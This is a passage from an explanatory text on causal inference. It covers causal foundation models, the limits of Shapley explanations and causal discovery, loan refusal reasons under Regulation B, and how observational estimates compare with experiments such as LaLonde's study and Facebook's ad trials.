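To turn estimated effects into decisions, a decision-maker also needs to know what the treatment costs. Suppose a training place costs 1,500, and a government values 1 of extra earnings as much as 1 of spending.

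| Age | Share of jobseekers | Effect of training | Effect minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 40% | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 30 to 50 | 40% | 1,600 | 100 |
| Over 50 | 20% | 300 | −1,200 |

Training everyone would gain 200 per jobseeker after costs. Training only those for whom the effect exceeds the cost would gain 440. Errors in the estimates matter only if they change who is trained. Estimating the youngest group's effect as 1,600 would be a large error, but it would not change who is trained. The smaller error of estimating the middle group's effect as 1,400 would exclude that group and lose 40 per jobseeker.

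Policy learning skips the separate estimates and searches for the best rule. Let r(X) be 1 for people a rule would treat and 0 for everyone else, and let c be the cost. The rule's gain over treating nobody is

E[r(X) × (Y(1) − Y(0) − c)]

which an analyst can estimate by replacing Y(1) − Y(0) with each person's doubly robust score. This works even for rules that nobody has tried, as long as some people of each kind were treated and some weren't. The analyst might calculate the gain for every possible age limit and choose the best, or search over short decision trees that a caseworker could apply by hand. The winning rule will look better than it is, because part of its lead is luck, so its gain should come from records that played no part in the search. If an unrecorded confounder biases the scores, the search will favour whichever groups the bias flatters.

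### Networks trained on simulated economies

All these methods start afresh with each dataset. Causal foundation models are neural networks that developers train once, on simulated data, and that analysts then apply to new datasets without retraining. Stith and colleagues describe the training as a cycle. A program draws a random causal system, consisting of a causal graph and equations for its variables, and uses it to generate a dataset D like one an analyst might have. It then intervenes in the simulated system to find the true answer to a causal question, such as the average outcome μₜ(x) for people with characteristics x under do(T = t). The network receives only D and the question, and gives a probability distribution q over possible answers. Training minimises the causal prior-data loss,

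E[−log q(μₜ(x) | x, t, D)]

which is small when the network assigns high probability to the true answer. The developers have to use simulations because real records never contain both potential outcomes. After many cycles, an analyst can give the network a real dataset and get an estimate, with a measure of uncertainty, in a single pass.

The first three such models differ in what they estimate and which systems they train on. CausalPFN estimates average potential outcomes and trains only on systems where unconfoundedness and overlap hold. Do-PFN estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under an intervention, and its simulations include hidden confounders. CausalFM, described in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025), estimates the distribution of Y(1) − Y(0). Its simulations are designed to match the analyst's setting,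 with separate versions for back-door adjustment, instruments and the front-door criterion.

Stith and colleagues compared the three methods with traditional ones on data derived from a US job-training study, with comparison groups from two national surveys, the CPS and the PSID. They simulated the earnings, so they knew the true effects. The table gives the typical error in conditional effects, in thousands of dollars, and the error in the average effect, as a share of its true size.

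| Method | Conditional effects, CPS / PSID | Average effect, CPS / PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 / 14.00 | 0.17 / 0.24 | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 / 20.20 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 12.34 / 22.27 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 9.04 / 13.65 | 0.28 / 0.04 | 30 minutes |
| Double machine learning | 9.96 / 15.45 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 30 minutes |
| X-learner | 11.90 / 20.30 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 45 minutes |
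| S-learner | 12.45 / 20.61 | 0.97 / 0.71 | 15 minutes |
| DR-learner | 13.45 / 24.09 | 0.89 / 0.64 | 30 minutes |
| Inverse probability weighting | none | 0.15 / 0.08 | not reported |

CausalPFN roughly matched the best traditional method, the T-learner, without any tuning. Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank their estimates of the average effect almost to zero, much as the S-learner did on the CPS data. Cresswell, one of the three researchers, also helped to develop CausalPFN, though the study released its code and results. The difference in speed is partly due to the researchers' decision to allow 15 minutes of tuning for each component model of the traditional methods. The ranking may not hold on other data, since inverse probability weighting did best here on average effects but had the largest bias in the 401(k) simulation. The simulated earnings depend only on recorded characteristics, which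 guarantees unconfoundedness, so the benchmark can't test how well any of these methods would perform with a hidden confounder.

A network trained on simulations inherits their assumptions about what is common. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, examined the simulated data behind CausalPFN, CausalFM and TabPFN. In most of these datasets, the raw difference between treated and untreated people was close to the true average effect, so there was little confounding to remove. A network trained on them will tend to correct too little when confounding is strong, and this bias may fade only slowly as the dataset grows. Adding the correction terms of the doubly robust score to the network's estimates reduced the problem, but worked less well on large datasets because TabPFN estimated propensity scores near 0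 or 1 poorly.

Mourao and colleagues found a similar bias in CausalPFN's estimates. In one of their two medical scenarios, the true effect was about 6 percentage points, and CausalPFN was off by about 3 points on average whether it had 200 patients or 1,000. Its 95 percent intervals narrowed as the data grew, so the share that contained the true effect fell from 76 to 54 percent. Intervals from ordinary logistic regression contained the true effect about 95 percent of the time at both sizes. Stith and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Mourao's team applied CausalPFN's calibration step, which might have widened the intervals.

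More varied simulations could reduce these errors, but they can't make up for a failure of unconfoundedness. The records of the 100 jobseekers discussed earlier fit two worlds, one where training is useless and one where it would raise the share who find work by 25 percentage points. A network's estimate would depend on how often its developers simulated each world. If they simulated only systems without hidden confounders, it would estimate an effect of zero. If they simulated both worlds equally often, its best single estimate would be 12.5 points, which is wrong in both.

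Some newer neural networks give a range for a causal effect instead of a single estimate. Stith and colleagues describe one that uses an instrumental variable to calculate bounds on an effect, and another that shows how much a hidden confounder of a given strength could change an estimate. The analyst still has to judge how strong such a confounder might be.

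## Can causes be read from a trained model or from the data alone?

An analyst who uses double machine learning or a causal forest has to name a treatment and defend an assumption about who gets it. It would be less work to train an ordinary predictive model and look at which features it relies on, or to let software find the causal graph in the records. Lenders already do something like checking a model's features when they tell applicants why they were refused.

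### What an explanation measures

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have savings. Those with savings repay 95 percent of the time, whatever their job. Those without savings repay 75 percent of the time if their job is steady and 35 percent if it is irregular. The lender doesn't ask about savings, but it does record the age of the applicant's car. Three quarters of people with a new car have savings, compared with a quarter of people with an old one. The car itself has no effect on repayment. Half of the applicants drive a new car and half have a steady job, and jobs are unrelated to both cars and savings. With enough records, a model will learn these chances of repayment:

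| Car | Steady job | Irregular job |
|---|---|---|
| New | 90% | 80% |
| Old | 80% | 50% |

Feature importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. In one common version, the analyst randomly shuffles a column of the data and measures how much the error grows. Here, shuffling the cars column increases the error by exactly as much as shuffling the jobs column.

Shapley values explain a single prediction. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a payoff fairly among players, and analysts use them to divide a prediction among features. The average prediction in the example is 75 percent, and an applicant with an old car and an irregular job gets 50, which leaves a shortfall of 25 points to explain. Taking the car into account first lowers the prediction from 75 to 65, the average for old cars, so the car accounts for 10 points and the job for the other 15.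 Starting with the job gives the reverse. The Shapley value of feature i averages over all such orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features already taken into account and v(S) is the average prediction when those features have the applicant's values. The car and the job both get −12.5.

These scores describe the model correctly. But if the applicant bought a new car, the prediction would rise to 80 percent while the true chance of repayment stayed at 50 percent. Getting a steady job would raise both to 80 percent. The explanation gives the two features the same score, so it doesn't show that only the job affects repayment. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, notes that this limitation also applies to models simple enough to read without any explanation method, since they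 too use whatever correlations reduce the error.

A real cause can also receive a score of zero. If a training course helps people repay only by getting them steady jobs, a model that already includes their jobs can predict repayment just as well without the course. Changing one input while holding the others fixed gives the wrong answer here, because taking the course would also change the job. A lender also can't learn from an explanation that owning a car is about to stop being a sign of savings. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that analysts usually apply explanation methods to a single trained model, and that the methods aren't meant to detect such shifts.

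### Ten models of the same houses

Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess showed in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017) that the variables a model selects can depend heavily on the sample it is trained on. They randomly split homes from the American Housing Survey into ten groups of about 5,000 and trained a LASSO model on each to predict house values from 150 variables. The ten models predicted about equally well. Each ignored more than half of the variables, but they ignored different ones, and few variables showed any stable pattern across the ten.

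Large houses have both more rooms and more floor area, so a model that uses one improves little when the other is added, and which one it keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. A homeowner might conclude from one model that an extra bathroom adds value, while another model might leave bathrooms out.

Accuracy doesn't show which formula is closer to the truth. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains that training selects only from the class of formulas the analyst allowed. A short formula may be short only because the analyst ruled out long ones. Liang also reports that simple economic theories predict how people value lotteries almost as well as flexible algorithms do, though the formulas look nothing alike.

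### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score.

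Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons in a lender's notice must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If "age of automobile" was a reason, for example, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. So the notice describes the scoring system, not what causes default.

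Even as a description, it leaves the lender some choice. The commentary allows lenders to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and to report the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for the car and 10 for income. If all applicants average 15 and 18, the shortfalls are 10 and 8, so the car is the main reason. If those who just passed average 12 and 19, the shortfalls are 7 and 9, so income is the main reason. For a score that adds up points, the shortfalls from the average for all applicants are the Shapley values with the sign reversed.

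These requirements remain in force in late 2026, although related guidance and rules have changed. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew dozens of the CFPB's guidance documents, including a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms and the *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), on whether lenders that use AI may pick reasons from a sample form when those reasons don't fit. The CFPB described the withdrawal as not necessarily final, and the withdrawal left the regulation in place. A later rule amended Regulation B from 21 July 2026, mainly by removing liability for policies that are neutral on paper but have discriminatory effects. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons for refusal.

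From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This will help an applicant whose file lists their car as older than it is, but an applicant whose file is accurate still won't learn what would make them more likely to repay.

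### Telling applicants what to change

Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse. The simplest method searches for the smallest change to an applicant's features that would reverse the decision. If the lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of repaying of at least 70 percent, the applicant with an old car and an irregular job can get a loan by changing either one. A new car is probably easier to get than a steady job, so a search for the easiest change would recommend the car.

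The applicant would get the loan but have only a 50 percent chance of repaying it. Someone who spent their savings on the car might be much less likely to repay, since the chance of repayment for a person with an irregular job is 95 percent with savings and 35 percent without them. If many applicants took the advice, the lender would expect 80 percent of them to repay, but about half would default.

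Ignoring causes can also make the advice needlessly demanding. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera, 2021) describes a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches 225,000. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 falls 25,000 short. If the balance stayed fixed, the applicant would need a salary of 100,000. But if 30 percent of any salary increase goes into the bank, a salary of 85,000 is enough, because the balance grows to 28,000. Working this out requires a causal model of the applicant's finances, which the lender's scoring formula doesn't contain.

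### Finding arrows in the records

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover the causal graph itself. Suppose a shop records whether its advertising, web traffic and sales are high or low each week. Each is high half the time. Traffic matches advertising in 80 percent of weeks, and sales match traffic in 80 percent. Once traffic is known, advertising gives no further help in predicting sales. Three graphs fit these records equally well:

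- Advertising → traffic → sales: adverts bring visitors, who buy things.
- Advertising ← traffic → sales: visitors buy things, and software buys more adverts when traffic is high.
- Advertising ← traffic ← sales: customers return to the site to track their orders, and the software responds to the traffic.

If adverts bring visitors, heavy advertising every week would produce high sales in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of weeks, compared with 32 percent for light advertising. Under either of the other two graphs, advertising would not affect sales, which would be high in half of all weeks. More weeks of records would not help determine which graph is correct, because all three are observationally equivalent.

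The records do rule out advertising → traffic ← sales, in which traffic is a collider. If that structure were correct, advertising and sales would be unrelated overall and become related when traffic is held fixed, the opposite of what the shop sees.

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses this difference to orient arrows. Suppose the shop also records rain, which keeps people at home browsing. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or with other variables held fixed. Advertising and rain are unrelated, so it removes their link. Neither is related to sales once traffic is fixed, so it removes those links too, leaving only traffic's links to the other three. Advertising and rain become related when traffic is fixed, so both must point into traffic. The last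 arrow must then run from traffic to sales, because if sales also pointed into traffic, sales and advertising would be unrelated overall. With rain recorded, the shop can therefore infer that advertising increases sales.

This reasoning assumes that the shop has recorded every common cause and that no two effects cancel out exactly. It also relies on statistical tests of independence. If a test misses a weak relation in a small dataset, the method deletes a real arrow, and that error can reverse other arrows. A variant called FCI allows for unrecorded common causes but leaves more arrows undetermined.

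On real data, these algorithms often find no causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, applied them to data on health, work, education and similar subjects. PC found at least one cause in 4 of 14 tasks, and FCI in 1. PC identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as one of the causes of unemployment, but it is more plausibly a result.

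### Clues in the noise

With only two variables, conditional independence can't show which one causes the other. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proposed another clue in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (2006). Suppose a shop's unit cost is equally often 1 above or 1 below normal. The shop passes the difference on to its price, then adds or subtracts another 1 for unrelated reasons. The best straight-line prediction of price from cost is equally often 1 too high or 1 too low, whatever the cost. The best straight-line prediction of cost from price puts the cost half as far from normal as the price. That prediction is right when the price is 2 above or below normal, but misses by 1 when the price is normal. Because the error depends on the price, price can't be the cause of cost.

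The clue disappears if both sources of variation follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), because the errors then look like pure noise whichever variable is treated as the cause. The method also assumes straight-line relationships and no hidden common causes.

Searching for a whole graph is harder, since ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops. NOTEARS, which Xun Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces this search with a smooth optimisation problem. A matrix W holds the strength of every possible arrow between d variables. The algorithm adjusts W to predict each variable from its supposed causes with the least squared error and few arrows, subject to

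trace(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

where ∘ means multiplying matching entries. The left side adds up the loops in the graph, so it is zero only when there are none.

The algorithm can fail because squared errors depend on the units. In the shop, cost has a variance of 1 and price has a variance of 2. An arrow from cost to price leaves a total error of 1 + 1 = 2, while the reverse arrow leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the algorithm correctly selects the first. If the shop records its prices in tens, the totals become 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 and 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52, and the algorithm wrongly selects the reverse arrow.

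In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021), Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald showed that the variables' variances could reveal the causal order in the usual simulated benchmarks. Each variable inherited variation from its causes and added some of its own, so variance tended to grow from cause to effect. Sorting the variables by variance and regressing each on the ones before it did about as well as NOTEARS. When the researchers put all the variables on the same scale, both methods lost their advantage.

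Rescaling the finished data was not enough. Reisach and others reported in 2023 that in many simulations, variables further along the arrows are also easier to predict from all the rest, and changing the units does not remove this clue. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec and colleagues, 2024) instead rescales each variable as the simulation creates it, before it influences the next, to remove both clues. Good scores on the older benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method would work on economic records, where the variance of a price may depend on whether it is recorded in dollars or cents.

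Zapata Gonzalez accepts that nobody can confirm a causal graph in practice, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, but recommends using one anyway because it makes the assumptions visible to others. That seems a good reason to draw a graph and have people who know the business debate it, but it doesn't justify acting on a graph that software produced unaided.

### Granger causality

Economists who work with time series have an older test, which Clive Granger proposed in 1969. X "Granger-causes" Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y that already use past values of Y:

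Var(Yₜ | past Y, past X) < Var(Yₜ | past Y)

where each side is the variance of the error in the best forecast. This is a statement about prediction. The order of events seems to guard against reverse causation, but people often act on what they expect. The central bank in the earlier example cut interest rates mostly when it knew the economy was weak. If past unemployment doesn't reveal that weakness, the cuts will Granger-cause higher unemployment, even though every cut reduces it.

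A Granger test can also miss a real effect. If a central bank offset every shock perfectly, inflation would be 2 percent every month. Past interest rates couldn't improve the inflation forecast, even though inflation would have varied widely without the bank's rate changes. For the test to measure an effect, the past data must include everything that influenced both X and later values of Y, which is the unconfoundedness assumption again.

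### Patterns that hold in more than one place

Comparing settings can provide evidence that a single dataset lacks. Suppose a lender works in two regions. In both, 40 percent of borrowers with heavy debts default, compared with 10 percent of other borrowers. Heavy debts are more common in the south, so 25 percent of borrowers default there, compared with 16 percent in the north. Debt collectors phone 80 percent of defaulters in both regions. They also phone 10 percent of borrowers who pay on time in the north, and 40 percent in the south. Defaulters therefore make up 60 percent of the borrowers who get calls in the north, but only 40 percent in the south.

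Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tests every set of features and keeps the sets whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting. In this example, the empty set fails because the overall default rates differ between settings. Phone calls fail both alone and combined with debts, so the only set that passes is debts alone. When several sets pass, the method returns only the features they all share.

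The method assumes that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way even when something disturbs other parts of the system. This requires that the settings don't affect the outcome directly and that there are no hidden confounders. If a slump in the south made people default more at every level of debt, no set of variables would pass. If the two regions were identical, every set would pass, including the empty one. In both cases the method would report no causes, as it did in five of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

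Stability doesn't prove causation either. *Feature salience* notes that confounding can be very stable when the relationships behind it are the same everywhere. If car ownership and savings were correlated in the same way in every region, a method that kept all stable predictors would keep car ownership as a predictor.

### Do causal features make predictions travel better?

Even if stability can't identify causes, known causes might still help a model predict well in new settings. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks, such as predicting income, poverty, unemployment and hospital readmission. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train models on some and test them on others. They used published research to pick features that almost certainly influence the outcome, then a wider set of features that arguably do.

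In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature predicted at least as well in new domains, within the margin of error, as models that used either causal set, and usually better. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models when they were moved to a new domain. In the five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the outcome, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Methods designed to learn stable relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

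The strictly causal models had very few features to work with. For hospital mortality, the researchers counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly just predicted the most common outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies the same puzzle. In slides on the paper, Reddy and colleagues report that a standard tree-based method was 69.9 percent accurate in new domains with the causal features, 76.7 percent with the arguably causal ones and 77.0 percent with all of them, so most of the gain came from adding features that might be causes. For a simple neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set, at 73.8 and 73.3 percent. Still, these results do not support the idea that removing non-causes makes predictions more accurate in new domains.

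Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to hidden confounders that differ between domains. Suppose the lender trains its model where half of the applicants have savings, then moves to a region where only a fifth do. A model that uses only jobs, the one recorded cause, predicts that 65 percent of people with irregular jobs in the new region will repay, but only 47 percent do. Including cars lowers the average prediction for this group to 60.5 percent, because old cars are more common in the new region, and reduces the error from 18 points to 13.5. Cars improve the prediction because they provide some information about savings, even though buying one still has no effect on repayment.

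In theory, predicting from direct causes guarantees the smallest worst-case error when all of those causes are recorded and the features can shift by any amount. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute this, but they doubt that ordinary datasets meet those conditions, and their simulations suggest that causal features predict better only when the shifts are strong. Their tasks also didn't involve people responding to a model, as the participants in Nairobi did when an app paid them according to how they used their phones.

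### What a very adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to make good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can bet 1 dollar at even odds that a farm will have a good harvest. A tester announces that the farmer will irrigate the field, but that hail will ruin the crop with probability q. If the chance of a good harvest with irrigation and no hail is p, the agent should bet as long as (1 − q)p is more than 0.5. An agent that stops betting when q passes 37.5 percent is acting as if p were 0.8. If the tester instead announces that the farmer won't irrigate, and the agent stops when q passes about 16.7 percent, it is acting as if the chance of a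 good harvest without hail were 0.6. Its bets imply that irrigation raises that chance by 20 percentage points, even if nobody can interpret the agent's internals.

Richens and Everitt generalise this argument using local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or shifting it by a set amount. If an agent chooses optimally after every local intervention on its environment, and after every random mixture of them, an observer can almost always reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the agent's payoff. If the agent has regret of up to δ, meaning its expected payoff can fall short of the best possible by that much, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links.

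The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and how its payoff depends on its decision and the environment. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and that the decision doesn't affect the payoff by changing the environment. A bet on a harvest satisfies this last condition, but a hotel's price doesn't, because it changes how many people book. The theorem would cover the hotel only if the payoff already included the effect of price, which is what the owner wants to learn. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result, that agents that pursue goals over many steps must have learned to predict what their actions do.

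None of this makes causes learnable from records alone. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, so no amount of training on such data will make it robust in their sense. The theorem is also compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results, because predicting well in a few new domains requires far less than deciding well after every possible intervention. Using the theorem to extract causes from a trading or pricing agent would first require establishing that the agent's regret is small after many kinds of interventions, and the direct way to test this is to carry them out.

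## How close do observational estimates come to experimental ones?

Researchers can't confirm unconfoundedness from observational records, but they can use a randomised experiment to measure the error in an estimate that relies on it. They compare the people treated in the experiment with untreated people from another source, instead of with the experiment's control group. If unconfoundedness holds and the method works, the resulting estimate should match the experimental one, apart from sampling error.

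### LaLonde's test

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986. It used the National Supported Work demonstration, a US programme of the 1970s that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and then tried to find them jobs. The women were on welfare, and the men had dropped out of school, been in prison or been addicted to drugs. The organisers assigned places at random.

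Imbens and Xu (2025) review the study and reanalyse its data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The programme raised 1978 earnings by about $886 among the 722 men in LaLonde's sample. Imbens and Xu equate this to roughly $4,500 in 2026. The gain for women was about $851.

LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, the CPS and the PSID. These men had little in common with the trainees. The trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 for the CPS men and $19,000 for the PSID men. Only 17 percent of the trainees were married, compared with 71 percent of the CPS men and 87 percent of the PSID men.

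LaLonde tried seven regression methods on six comparison groups drawn from surveys, some of them narrowed to resemble the trainees more closely. With the experiment's own control group, all seven methods gave similar answers. With the survey groups, the methods often estimated that training had greatly reduced earnings, with standard errors small enough to look convincing, and the estimates varied widely between methods. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the accurate ones. More elaborate models, which also described who joined the programme, came somewhat closer to the experimental result but still gave a wide range of answers. LaLonde warned policymakers that such evaluations might contain "large and unknown biases".

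### Methods that agree with each other

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported that newer methods could recover the experimental answer. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, 62 percent of LaLonde's treatment group, so they could adjust for two years of past earnings. In this subsample, the experiment showed a gain of $1,794. Simply comparing the trainees' average earnings with those of the survey men would have suggested a loss of $8,497 (CPS) or $15,204 (PSID). Dehejia and Wahba estimated everyone's propensity score, dropped survey men who were unlike any trainee, and compared the rest with the trainees, which produced estimates close to the experimental one.

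Imbens and Xu applied nine adjustment methods to the same subsample, from ordinary regression to double machine learning. With the full PSID group, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. To ensure overlap, they then dropped trainees who had no close counterpart in the survey and matched each remaining trainee with one man from the survey. This left 164 pairs for the CPS and 80 for the PSID. Dropping trainees can change the average effect, so the researchers also recalculated the experimental benchmark for those who remained.

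After this trimming, the methods agreed much better. The estimates from the CPS pairs were all around the new benchmark of $1,911. The estimates from the PSID pairs were all negative, while the benchmark was $306, but there were so few pairs that the difference could be due to chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, most estimates were negative even when overlap was good.

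The methods agree because they all estimate the same quantity, the difference in earnings between trainees and men in the survey with the same recorded characteristics. The methods differ most in how they extrapolate, and good overlap between the groups reduces the need to do so. But this difference in earnings equals the effect of training only if there are no unrecorded confounders.

A placebo test checks for such factors by estimating an effect that must be zero. The training came too late to change 1975 earnings, so Imbens and Xu treated those earnings as the outcome and adjusted for the earlier characteristics, including 1974 earnings. With the experimental control group, the estimated effect was close to zero. With either survey group, every method produced a large negative estimate, even after trimming.

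Suppose a trainee and a man from the survey have the same age and schooling and both earned $4,000 in 1974, but in 1975 the trainee earned $1,000 and the other man earned $5,000. Training can't explain that gap. If a lost job explains it, the main analysis's adjustment for 1975 earnings might be enough to make the two men comparable. If the trainee also has a lasting disadvantage that isn't on record, he would probably have earned less in 1978 as well, and the estimated effect of training would be too low. Failing the placebo test shows that there is a problem but not which kind, so it doesn't prove that the main estimate is wrong.

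A researcher without the experiment would have had no good reason to trust the CPS estimates, even though they turned out to be accurate. Imbens and Xu describe that combination of subsample and survey as an apparent outlier, and suspect that it gave researchers false confidence. The accuracy didn't extend to conditional effects, which ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the full CPS group. The full CPS estimates were negative for more than a quarter of trainees, so an employment office that used them to decide whom to train would have turned away many people whom the programme helped.

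Imbens and Xu contrast this with a survey of people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s, which researchers had used to study how prize size affects later earnings. Winners of large and small prizes differed somewhat, probably because some had bought more tickets or were more likely to answer the survey. But the survey covered six years of earnings before the win, and prize size had no apparent effect on them once the analysis adjusted for other characteristics. The estimates for later earnings are much more credible as a result, because chance had already made the groups fairly similar and any important remaining difference would probably have shown up in the earlier earnings.

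### Who sees an advertisement

Advertisers have far more data than LaLonde did. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median size of about 7.4 million users. Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's target audience into a test group, who could see the ad, and a control group, who couldn't. When the ad won a place on a control user's page, Facebook showed the runner-up ad instead.

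In the median experiment, 23 percent of the test group never saw the ad. The researchers therefore made a comparison that an advertiser without a control group could have made, between test users who saw the ad and those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of what each user would do.

The people who see an ad are often those who were likely to buy anyway. To see it, a user has to visit Facebook during the campaign, and frequent visitors tend to be more active across the web, including in online shops. The ad also has to win an auction that depends on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and the estimated probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants. Chance also affects exposure, for example through whether a user scrolls far enough down the page, so overlap can still hold, meaning that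 users with the same characteristics could either see the ad or miss it.

The results are expressed as lift, the percentage by which ads increase an action among people who see them. The table gives the median lift for actions at three stages of a purchase.

| Stage | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
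| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose the people who see a campaign's ads make 1,050 purchases and would have made 1,000 without the ads, a lift of 5 percent. An analyst who estimates a lift of 24 percent will credit the ads with about 203 purchases instead of 50. If each purchase is worth $10 and the campaign costs $1,000, the campaign will seem to have made a profit of about $1,030 when it actually lost $500.

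The error for a typical campaign was larger than the gap between these medians. At the late stage, the median difference between the double machine learning estimate and the experimental one was 57 percentage points. Across all stages, the two estimates differed by more than chance could explain in about three quarters of cases. Double machine learning still improved on the unadjusted comparison in about four out of five cases.

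Gordon and colleagues consider this more a data problem than a model problem. They used flexible neural networks and huge samples, but their records left out much of what determined who saw the ads. They recorded most user features on the Sunday before a campaign began, and Facebook's prediction for each user only when that user was first considered in the auction. Facebook keeps updating its predictions during a campaign. Someone who starts shopping for a sofa on Wednesday becomes more likely both to see a sofa ad and to buy a sofa, but Sunday's records don't include this new interest. A placebo test on last month's purchases could also miss the resulting bias.

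To fix the problem, Facebook would have to store the information behind each auction, probably billions of them a day, and the researchers doubt that it could justify the cost. Their diagnosis is partly a conjecture, since they didn't have the data to test it. But they cite a 2021 paper by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding platform, kept detailed records of each bid, and accurately recovered an experimental result with a method designed for those records.

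The methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when a larger share of the test group hadn't seen the ad, and when few people would have bought without it, because that leaves less scope for selection. The average error was still high even in these cases.

### Paying for customers who were already coming

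eBay's experience with search advertising shows how this kind of error can misdirect a budget. A company can pay a search engine to show its ad to people who search for a particular word. People who click on the ad often go on to buy something, so the ad seems to work. But they searched because they already wanted to buy.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large experiments at eBay and found that the returns from paid search ads were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested. Ads for searches that included a brand name had no measurable short-term benefit. Suppose 80 people who search for "eBay" click on the ad and buy something, and another 20 buy after clicking on the free, ordinary link below it. A report based on clicks credits the ad with 80 sales. If eBay drops the ad and all 100 people buy through the free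 link, it loses no sales and saves the cost of the ad.

For searches without a brand name, the ads did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on frequent customers whose purchases the ads didn't change, so the average return was negative. In both cases, the correlation between clicks and sales had made unprofitable ads look profitable.

### Thirty-seven training trials

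The most favourable evidence so far comes from job training, the subject of LaLonde's study. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) compared double machine learning with 37 randomised trials of US training and employment schemes. They used tax records covering all American adults from 1999 to 2025, rather than a survey. For each trial, they trained a model on non-participants of similar ages in the same counties and used it to predict what participants would have earned without the scheme. The model's inputs included five years of earnings, past industries, family circumstances and neighbourhood.

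The observational and experimental estimates had a correlation of 0.93. For Year Up United, which gives young adults training followed by an internship, the observational estimate was a gain of $10,116 a year and the experimental estimate was $9,627. These and the other results here are averages for the period from two to five years after enrolment.

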